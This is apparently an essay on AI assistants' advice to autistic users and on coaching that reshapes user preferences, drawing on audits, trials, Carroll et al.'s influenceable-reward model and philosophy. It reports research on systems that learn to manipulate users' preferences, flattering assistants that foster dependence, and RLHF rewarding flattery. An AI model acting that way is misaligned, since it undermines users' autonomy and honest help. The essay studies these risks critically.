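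Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in half of the 72 combinations, mostly toward caution. The models more often advised autistic users to stick with a favourite film instead of trying a new one, to stay home instead of going on a date, and to let a stranger's rudeness go. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly four times as likely to recommend the familiar choice after disclosure. Disclosure made hardly any difference in dilemmas about honesty, meanness and low intelligence.

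Stereotypes explain only part of this. When "introverted" strongly changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to an invitation dilemma, "autistic" tended to as well (correlation 0.55). But averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the correlations were low in every model, from 0.01 to 0.33. The models may be careful with anyone who mentions a diagnosis, or may say what they have learned autistic people like to hear. Wohn and colleagues didn't test other diagnoses, so the audit can't separate these explanations.

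It also can't show which advice was right. In the dilemma about drinks, the user is already tired, and a tired person might reasonably object to a model that nearly always says to go, so the 15.5% isn't a correct baseline for judging the 74.4%. The finding is that one word about the user changed the advice when everything else about the evening stayed the same. The same shift would have been easy to defend if the user had said that noisy bars give him headaches.

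### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed some of these results, along with longer answers in ordinary prose, to 11 autistic adults in the United States. The participants disagreed, and some found the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. One appreciated it because they didn't want to be pushed into something that would end in burnout. Another said of the cautious answers, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A third was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, though a fourth thought the advice made some sense.

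One participant noticed that in some examples the models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. So an assistant can shelter people and push them to conform in the same conversation, for example by advising them to skip a party, or to keep quiet about their hobbies if they have to go.

Most of the 11 participants would still tell an assistant that they were autistic when they wanted advice about other people. Several liked the concrete, step-by-step answers that disclosure seemed to produce, and one called the answers given without it "word vomit". Their suggestions were mostly about being specific. A user could describe the traits that matter to the question without mentioning autism, or ask with and without disclosure and compare the answers. One participant wanted to be able to say whether they were trying to understand themselves or to get on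 better among neurotypical people. That would also help the employee with the blunt email, since the same draft calls for different help depending on the employee's goal.

The interviews also suggest that people judge advice less harshly once they see a reason for it. When participants saw only bar charts of what the models recommended, many assumed the reasoning was condescending. Some changed their minds after reading a model's explanation, which might be about the user's comfort. This could mean the advice was better than it looked, or that a fluent explanation makes biased advice easier to accept, especially since a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

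Eleven people can show a range of reactions but not how common each is, and the researchers had picked the examples. The audit's dilemmas were artificial, and the models had to choose one of two options, whereas in a real conversation an assistant could suggest going for one drink and leaving early. All six models came out between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and several were small, cheap versions. The 74.4% figure is for Claude 3.5 Haiku and may not hold for the Claude models people use now.

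### Newer models, with and without instructions

In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested more recent models for the opposite risk, that an assistant will coach neurodivergent people to hide who they are. They put 24 questions to GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions were about planning tasks, technical ideas or distress, while others asked outright for help to seem more normal.

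The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they had no background information. In the second, they had a profile of a user with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, including how the user liked to communicate. In the third, they had the profile and a set of instructions, including one not to advise the user to mask or "seem normal". Two AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how much it encouraged masking.

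| Average masking score (0 to 4) | No information | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The fall in the last column (44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5) shows mainly that the models follow instructions. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower final scores, 0.29 and 0.40, which would make the fall bigger. The middle column is more informative. Describing the user as neurodivergent made the answers longer and more structured, and cut hedging words such as "maybe" by more than three-quarters, but the models encouraged masking almost as much as before.

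This can be reconciled with the audit. Wohn's team measured whether a model's advice to an autistic user is to go somewhere, while Gupta and Buryi measured whether the advice is to act differently once there. A diagnosis could easily affect the first kind of advice without affecting the second. But the two tests used different models, so nobody has yet shown both results in the same one.

The scores are low partly because they average over all the questions, most of which gave a model little reason to recommend masking. The biggest drop came in the questions that asked for help with masking. One user wrote that their boss kept telling them to "read the room" in meetings, and asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without instructions, both models gave practical tips on behaving like a neurotypical person. With the instructions, one told the user, "That's a them problem, not a you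 problem," and both offered to help work out what the boss meant.

Helping the user work out what the boss means is probably better, since it gives the user something to act on. But a boss who keeps complaining is also a problem for the user, whoever is at fault. Gupta and Buryi count any encouragement to mask as harm, so by their measure an assistant would score badly for helping a job applicant look comfortable through a half-hour interview she cares about. A blanket rule against such advice replaces one norm with another, still without asking users what they want.

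No neurodivergent people rated the answers. The AI judges agreed well about masking, but they agreed so poorly about infantilising and stereotyping that those scores are useless. The test therefore can't show whether newer models still give the kind of advice that angered Wohn's participants. The models tested are also no longer new. OpenAI's release notes show that it was already withdrawing GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before the paper's date.

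### When help with writing becomes masking

Many autistic people who use ChatGPT want the kind of help that Gupta and Buryi's instructions would forbid. Ma and colleagues labelled the benefits described in the posts they analysed, and the largest group, 86 of 239 labels, was translation between autistic and neurotypical styles. One user ran drafts through ChatGPT to "humanize my words" and sound less like an AI. Others rehearsed difficult conversations with it, or used it to speak for them when they couldn't.

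Ma and colleagues also found a risk they call automated masking, which made up 16 of the 50 risk labels. One user relied on ChatGPT more and more because the results were good, until "I couldn't even send an email without running through ChatGPT". The user felt that algorithms were now dealing with people on their behalf, and called it "the ultimate masking". Another warned that users were giving up their own voice and their chance to grow.

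Yet some posters valued ChatGPT because they didn't have to mask with it. One wrote that it wouldn't take offence at a reply that was too matter-of-fact. So a person can write as they please only to ChatGPT and still use it to change how they write to everyone else.

Some autistic posters rejected the technology altogether. They objected to its effect on the environment and on artists' jobs, and one wrote that autism was no excuse for plagiarising other people's work. One had stopped using AI despite thinking it could make life easier, particularly for autistic people who struggle with interacting. Better email coaching wouldn't answer these objections, but they do count against treating an assistant as an adequate substitute for changes at work, since an employer who offers only a chatbot gives these people no help they would use.

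The labels don't count users, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the posters were autistic or that they had written the posts themselves. People who speak or write little are probably missing from the sample.

Other researchers describe the pressure in the models' answers themselves. In a 2025 study cited by Ma's team, Park and colleagues write of a "bias paradox" in which a model can sound supportive of autistic people while treating neurotypical communication as the proper kind. Gupta and Buryi summarise a survey of 61 Reddit communities by Carik and colleagues, which found the same complaint from neurodivergent users, many of whom write standing instructions to get answers that suit them. This works, but it takes time and some skill, and people content with the default don't have to do it.

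The effect extends beyond neurodivergence to culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI model suggesting how to finish their sentences. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans', both in what they described and in how they described it. For example, the model would suggest Christmas as a favourite festival. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans but had to correct them more often, so they saved less time.

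The norm in this experiment was American, not that of the Indian writers' own majority. An Indian writing about Diwali for other Indians has no reason to sound American. In the blunt email example, the employee's colleagues may at least prefer softer wording. An assistant can also impose a style that no majority has chosen. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the tone or style of its everyday "Instant" models, making them first more conversational, then more measured, and later less likely to use teasing follow-ups. These updates concerned how ChatGPT talks to its users, but if they also affect the drafts it writes, a product team's adjustment could change how polite emails sound for millions of people.

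### Trials of social coaching

Autistic users and a professional had already judged such advice differently in a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues. Eleven autistic adults put questions about difficulties at work to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a person whose identity the researchers disguised, and they strongly preferred the chatbot. Wohn and colleagues recount that the participants liked its structured answers and earnest tone, though some found that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them. A professional who coached autistic job-seekers thought that some of the chatbot's advice was questionable and that it often took a neurotypical point of view.

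Neither the participants' judgement nor the coach's settles whether the advice was good. The participants knew what they found useful but, having asked because they were unsure, couldn't easily tell whether the advice would work on their colleagues. The coach had seen more workplaces but didn't have to live with the result. A better test would have been to ask the participants a month later what they had tried at work and what had happened.

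Trials of coaching programs usually measure something narrower. Noora, a chatbot developed at Stanford University, trains people to respond with empathy. It makes a statement a friend might make, the user replies, and Noora comments on the reply. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Their participants were aged 11 to 35, could hold a conversation and had difficulty with empathetic replies. The researchers randomly assigned them to start immediately or wait. Those who started immediately practised ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

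People who had used Noora gave more empathetic replies than those on a waiting list, both in the exercises and in ordinary conversation. Most users were satisfied with the program, and some felt more confident. Because participants were assigned at random, the practice probably caused the improvement. The carry-over to conversation is impressive because people often don't use what they learn in a lesson elsewhere.

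But the researchers decided what counted as an empathetic reply. If a friend said her cat had died, "I'm so sorry, how are you doing?" would score well. Some autistic people show sympathy by describing a similar loss of their own, and a scoring system could easily count that as a failure, even if the friend found it comforting. The trial shows that people learned to give the replies the program teaches, but not that their friends felt better understood or that the users made more friends.

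This doesn't make the training objectionable. Most of the autistic adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey accepted conversation skills as a goal. An adult who signs up for four weeks of practice has presumably decided the skill is worth having, though an eleven-year-old may not have. For users of any age, a fairer measure of success would include progress toward a goal the user picked beforehand and the opinions of people they actually talk to, some of them autistic.

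### Three ways to answer the blunt email

The employee's request can bring together most of these problems in a few lines. Suppose he has written this to a colleague, Sam, and asks for a less blunt version:

> The figures are wrong again. I need a corrected file by noon on Thursday or the report will be late. Check them before you send them this time.

An assistant could rewrite it without comment:

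> Hi Sam, thanks so much for sending this over! I spotted a few small things in the figures that might need another look. Whenever you get a chance, could you send an updated version? Really appreciate your help!

This version is much friendlier, but the report will probably be late because the message no longer mentions the deadline. It also reduces the errors to "a few small things" and doesn't tell Sam that this has happened before. An employee who skims the draft may not notice what is missing until Thursday afternoon. The example is invented and deliberately bad, but the grammar edits in the essay experiment also changed the meaning. A good rewrite without an explanation would keep all the facts, but the employee would still have little idea why it was better.

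The assistant could instead rewrite the email and say what it changed:

> Hi Sam, some of the figures are wrong, as they were last time. I need a corrected file by noon on Thursday so that the report isn't late. Could you check the figures before you send it?

Below this it might add: "I kept the deadline and the point that this has happened before. I cut 'this time', which Sam could take as a telling-off, and turned the last instruction into a question." The employee can read that in ten seconds and put back anything he wants, including "this time" if he means Sam to feel told off.

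The note has to make clear how much the assistant is guessing. The assistant has never met Sam, so it should write "could take" rather than "will sound rude". This matters because, as the reactions of Wohn's participants suggest, people may accept a change they didn't need merely because it comes with a sensible-sounding reason.

In the third kind of answer, the assistant leaves the email unchanged and describes how it may come across: "Sam will know what is wrong and when you need it. 'Again' and 'this time' both point to the earlier mistake, and 'this time' may sound like a reprimand. If the two of you usually write like this, he may not notice the tone." The employee might delete two words or send the email as it stands, and in either case Sam reads only what the employee wrote.

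This is closest to what Ma and colleagues want developers to try, which is annotating autistic people's messages instead of correcting them. A label might explain, for example, that directness shows honesty and not aggression. The reader would then share the work of understanding, as with tools that coach non-autistic people. Such a label would suit a message that is merely brief, but it would be misleading here because the employee is annoyed with Sam. Labeling every email could also lead colleagues to guess at a diagnosis that the employee has chosen not to mention.

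An explanation alone doesn't give him the new version he asked for. If he is exhausted or finds rewording difficult, it leaves him with the task he wanted help with. From his side, that is close to a refusal, even though it may look respectful.

When an assistant knows nothing else about the user, the rewrite with a short note is the best default, because it does what he asked and he can check it easily. If he replies that he just wants the text, the assistant should drop the notes, except to mention any change to a fact or a deadline. If he says he wants to get better at this, or can no longer send anything without checking it first, the explanation alone is more useful, perhaps with an offer to look at his second attempt.

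He might also mention that he is autistic. If he likes things spelled out, that could be a reason to make the note more concrete. But his diagnosis doesn't tell the assistant how Sam reads email, so it isn't a reason to soften the email further, advise him against writing to Sam at all, or tell him that the bluntness is Sam's problem.

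## Preference shaping: when coaching changes what the user wants

Suppose the employee who asked for a less blunt email keeps asking for softer drafts for a year, and by the end he likes that style and winces at his old messages. His approval shows that he is content, but it isn't enough to show that the coaching was good for him, because the drafts may have shaped the taste he now judges them by. After a year of stiff, formal drafts, he might have come to like those instead.

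A changed preference isn't a sign of harm either. Someone who takes up running may come to love it, and nobody discounts what they say about it now because they used to hate it. Adaptive preferences are formed by adjusting to a restricted life. The employee's taste may instead have adjusted to the help itself, and it is hard to tell when such a change counts in favour of the help.

### A model in which preferences can change

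Most methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes, and a reward function scores the result. To this they add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can now change the person as well as the world:

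$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the world moves to state *s* and the person to state θ at the next step, given their current states and the action *a*. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same email can score well under the person's old reward function and badly under his new one. Carroll et al. call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

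In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one 100 points. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

### Four months of email coaching

How the employee rates an assistant's help can depend on whether he rates it before or after it changes what he wants. In an invented example, the assistant can give him light edits, which fix mistakes and leave his tone alone, or rewrites in the style most of his colleagues use. At first, he values a month of light edits at 6 and a month of rewrites at 4. A month of rewrites permanently changes these values to 2 for light edits and 9 for rewrites.

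| Preferences used to judge | Four months of light edits | Four months of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has in each month | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 4 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 31 |
| His initial preferences | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| His changed preferences | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 9 = 36 |

Rewrites win on the first and third rows and lose on the second, though the emails are the same throughout. Counting rows won't settle whether the rewrites are better, because different kinds of change can produce the same numbers. The user could equally be an employee who has learned to stop insulting people, and then most of us would side with the changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

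How far ahead the system plans also matters. Judged month by month, rewrites are behind after one month (4 to 6) and ahead after two (13 to 12), and their lead grows by three points every month after that. Carroll's team prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up scores as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

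### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. Applied to the employee, they come out as follows:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice for the employee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Rewrites, 31 to 24 | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Rewrites, 36 to 24 | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
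| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Light edits, 24 to 16 | Holds him to wishes he may have good reason to drop |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Light edits, if he would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping him develop better preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Light edits | Forbids welcome influence too, and may leave little to do |
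| Myopic reward | His current ones, one step at a time | Light edits, 6 to 4 in the first month | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Depends on what "doing nothing" means | May allow only inaction |

Under final reward, light edits score 24 rather than 8, because an employee who gets only light edits keeps his original preferences.

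Existing systems resemble some of these. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can be seen as close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected their judgement.

Initial reward can trap people, even though it looks like the respectful choice. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will go on encouraging them. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because someone whose preferences it has locked in may ask for more of the same. Initial reward can also push people into changes they will regret. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once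 he had it. A system that optimized for his initial ambition would help him become a poet and then keep him in that life.

ParetoUD is Carroll's own proposal for avoiding a choice between the man's earlier and later selves. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable", which means that every reachable set of preferences rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

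Here *EU* is the expected total score, π is the policy, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without becoming worse for another.

For the employee, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If he would otherwise get light edits, rewrites fail, because his initial preferences score them at 16, against 24 for light edits. Even a single month of rewrites fails, at 22. If his employer's email coach already rewrites everything, switching to light edits fails, because his changed preferences score the switch at 8, against 36 for continued rewrites. If doing nothing means no help at all, which is worth 0 under both his initial and changed preferences, both kinds of help pass and the rule doesn't rank them.

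Requiring both sets of preferences to agree therefore tends to protect whichever came first. The requirement still helps identify assistance the employee would welcome under either set, such as a warning that he has typed the wrong date. An assistant can give that help freely and save its caution for advice about tone.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that the employee could settle the matter in advance by agreeing to be changed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that, on her account, some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned otherwise, as a first taste of durian does, and some also alter their core preferences and values. Becoming a parent does both. Paul (2019) imagines someone invited to become a vampire, who can find out as much as any human can and still not know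 what it will be like. Friends who have already turned may recommend it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

The employee is better placed than that, because he works with people who write softly, can ask them about it, and can try the style for a week. A single email rarely transforms anyone, but *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformations build up gradually. A year of drafts could change him this way without his ever deciding to become a different sort of writer. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could put that question to him honestly, but wanting to find out doesn't make the result good.

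Richard Pettigrew answers in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we should give weight to our past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average score. If the changed employee's preferences get weight *w* and his initial ones get the rest, rewrites score 16 + 20*w* and light edits score 24 − 16*w*. Rewrites score higher once *w* is above 2/9, or about 22%, so the employee has to discount his future self heavily to justify staying as he is.

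This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result depends on how strong the new preferences are. If the rewrites had left him mildly pleased, at 5 a month, he would have needed to give his changed self much more weight. A system that creates intense tastes therefore does better than one that creates mild ones. It also seems odd to count the wishes of a self who will exist only if the assistant produces him.

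Agnes Callard focuses more on how a person moves from one set of values to another. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp, like a student who takes a music class because she hopes to love music she can't yet follow. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest partly on something that already appeals to her, such as a good grade or a pleasant evening, and partly on the value she hopes to come to see. Thomason's review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *Aspiration*, contrasts this with a single decision to be changed, after which the change happens by itself. Thomason explains that aspiration is gradual and includes fits and starts. Even prospective parents approach the change gradually, by imagining the life and spending time with children first.

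Callard's account best distinguishes learning from being moulded. Imagine two employees who both end the year preferring soft emails. One noticed that colleagues had stopped bringing him problems and wanted to become easier to talk to. He compared drafts with the replies they got, rejected some suggestions as gushing, and gradually came to care whether people felt at ease. The other pasted in his drafts, sent the results and got used to how they sounded. Carroll's model could give both men the same numbers, and Pettigrew's average would treat them alike if the weights were the same. Callard's account separates them because only the first was working toward a value he partly understood.

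Coaching doesn't spoil the first man's achievement either. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard, who calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they know their grasp of the value is still poor and so depend on teachers and coaches. The assistant can fill that role if the user gets better at disagreeing with it.

Aspiration is an imperfect test. A recruit to a sect may sincerely strive toward values the leader has chosen for him. People also change for the better without trying to, as when someone learns to like jazz because a flatmate plays it every evening. So the second man's new taste may be harmless, but there is no sign that he would have noticed if it were harmful.

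### Writing suggestions and attitudes

Experiments show that AI writing help can shift what people think, at least briefly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. These suggestions affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

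In a larger follow-up with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that again gave people biased suggestions as they wrote (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants moved toward the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even in people who had accepted none of the suggestions.

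*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Writers who work with such an assistant evaluate and build on its suggestions instead of searching their own memory for ideas. That would explain why rejecting a suggestion doesn't fully protect the writer, who has still spent time thinking about it.

Warning people about the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the shift either, though Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*) that her team had expected it to offer some protection. So the short note under a rewritten email lets the employee catch a missing deadline, but it may do nothing to stop his taste from drifting.

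These results are the best-controlled evidence on influence, but they are among the weakest on lasting change. The researchers measured attitudes after a single writing task, so we can't tell whether the shift lasted even a few days. An opinion about the death penalty also differs from a preference about how to sound. People's sense of their own voice could be harder to change than a view they rarely think about, or it could be easier because they use their voice every day.

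### Advice that people follow

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people follow an AI assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies.

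People didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Among those with very severe problems, 62% reported following the assistant's advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Yet at the follow-up, people who had received personal advice had no higher wellbeing than those who had talked about gardening or football.

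People can follow advice without wanting anything new. A woman who asks how to sleep better and then puts her phone in another room has the same goal as before. The trial shows that an assistant can change behavior quickly, which is how a habit might begin, but it didn't measure whether anyone's goals had changed. It also relied on people's own reports of what they did, and some may have wanted to look cooperative.

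### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

A study of real use gives more direct evidence on whether approval can be trusted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Having the assistant write a personal message or make a personal decision can create the risk of acting in ways that don't fit one's values.

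Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample, there were signs that someone had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. A typical complaint was "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the assistant.

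In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher. So approval is a doubtful guide even before coaching has changed the person. Still, some users may like handing over decisions, and doing so needn't conflict with their values.

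Sharma's team also don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. Most people can't navigate by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, but they still get where they want to go. By that standard, the employee loses nothing important if he forgets how to phrase a polite refusal, but he does if he can no longer tell whether a draft says what he means.

The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Moderate and severe cases became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study shows that people sometimes approve of an assistant speaking for them and sometimes regret it, but it provides no evidence that their preferences changed.

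### Trials that last for weeks

The clearest evidence of a shift in preferences comes from one part of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day trial with OpenAI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

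| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the personal conversations probably caused the difference between the first and third groups. Participants whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, but the causation could run the other way, because people who enjoy such conversations may invite more validation. The third group's result is reassuring for someone who only wants a report proofread, but asking for help with an email to a colleague who has let you down is closer to what the first group did.

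In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to describe an emotional experience to an AI or a human stranger for just five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

Two other trials had similar results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. By the end of a three-week study, users of a flattering assistant were almost as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. When offered several styles, most people chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought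 its advice was better.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. Participants became more willing to take the advice from session to session. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort held steady in the third group, where the model had participants' questionnaire answers but no memory of earlier chats. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces people less easily. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't show how these attitudes would have changed without one.

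Only one of these recent studies covers a period close to the employee's year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. But users chose for themselves whether to continue, and loneliness could both keep someone chatting and lower their wellbeing. Nearly two-thirds of the original users were also missing from the second survey, although the researchers tried to correct for that.

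Together, the trials make it likely that repeated personal conversations change whom people want to talk to, for at least as long as the conversations last. None of the trials took the assistant away for a few months and then asked again. They also studied whom people want to talk to, not how they speak or write, so the employee's new taste remains a plausible extrapolation. An experiment that tests it is feasible, since *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) kept 89% of 2,028 British adults in a four-week trial of models with different degrees of relationship-seeking behavior. Researchers could vary the style of email help in the same way, withdraw the help, and see which style people then write in and prefer.

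Such an experiment would need a control group that doesn't get the help, because preferences also change on their own. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals shift over months as they age and their circumstances change. A promotion to manager might have softened the employee's emails even without an assistant.

### Safeguards over time

Asking users now and then whether they still want the coaching is a weak safeguard, because the coaching may have changed their answer. Suppose the assistant asks the employee every three months whether to go on softening his drafts. If the rewrites have changed him as in the example, he will say yes, by 9 to 2. Carroll's team found the same weakness in periodic retraining. A review is more informative if he first writes for a week without help and then compares the results with the assistant's drafts, though one week may be too short. *Stayin'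 Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to reconsider their preferences after a delay that was probably too short to catch slower changes. It also had few participants, most of them already frequent users.

A record of his original aims would let the review compare the results with something the coaching hasn't altered. On the first day he might write, "I want people to stop thinking I'm angry. I don't want to sound like everyone else." A year later the assistant can show him both sentences. He may find that people no longer think he's angry, but that he now sounds like everyone else. A general question about satisfaction wouldn't have revealed this.

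But the record shouldn't bind him. Carroll's paper opens with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. Enforcing the old instruction might protect her from a weak moment or overrule a considered change of mind, and the assistant can't always tell which. Reminding her of the instruction takes little effort and leaves the decision with her. The employee should also be able to revise or delete his record, since it is one more thing the assistant remembers about him.

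The assistant can also fade its coaching, much as therapists in discrete trial training withdraw their prompts. It might rewrite emails for the first month, mark doubtful phrases in the second, and then comment only when he asks. This protects his ability to write alone and gives him more chances to disagree. But therapists fade prompts so that the new behaviour will last without them, so fading can entrench a majority norm as easily as it can reduce someone's reliance on the assistant. It works as a safeguard only if the assistant also stops presenting the soft style as the target. It suits only people who want to learn to write such emails themselves.

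The fourth safeguard, which developers control, is not to train on engagement. If a company rewards its model for longer chats or more frequent visits, it also rewards whatever makes users need the model, including lost confidence in their own writing. Dropping that signal removes one incentive, but thumbs-up ratings can bring it back, given how users rated the conversations in Sharma's study. Rewarding the model over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either, since flattery can be rewarded within a single reply.

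Better signals would depend less on the user's taste. A developer could test whether people who asked to improve their emails write clearer ones without help, or whether their colleagues understand the requests in those emails. These measures also have norms built into them, but a coach can't raise its score on them just by getting the user to like its drafts.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an assistant can shift a user's preferences. Developers would estimate how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy, measure how far the assistant has moved them from that path, and cap both the shift in any one step and the total. This would catch a fast drift that nobody intended. But the cap ignores the direction of the change, so a man who works hard to become kinder could exceed it while a small, unwelcome nudge stays under it. Also, nobody can observe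 the baseline path for an individual. Developers could more realistically estimate it for large groups by comparing users who get different versions of the assistant, and could investigate any version that makes thousands of people's writing converge.

The assistant could easily combine a few of these measures for the employee. After some months, it could suggest that he write his next ten emails himself, then show him his first-day note and a few messages from before the coaching began. If he still prefers the softer style and can explain what it does for his readers, the assistant has good reason to take his word. If he only says that the old emails sound wrong, it could offer a month of light edits. He may dislike them at first, so the assistant should tell him beforehand that the trial is meant to test whether the dislike lasts.
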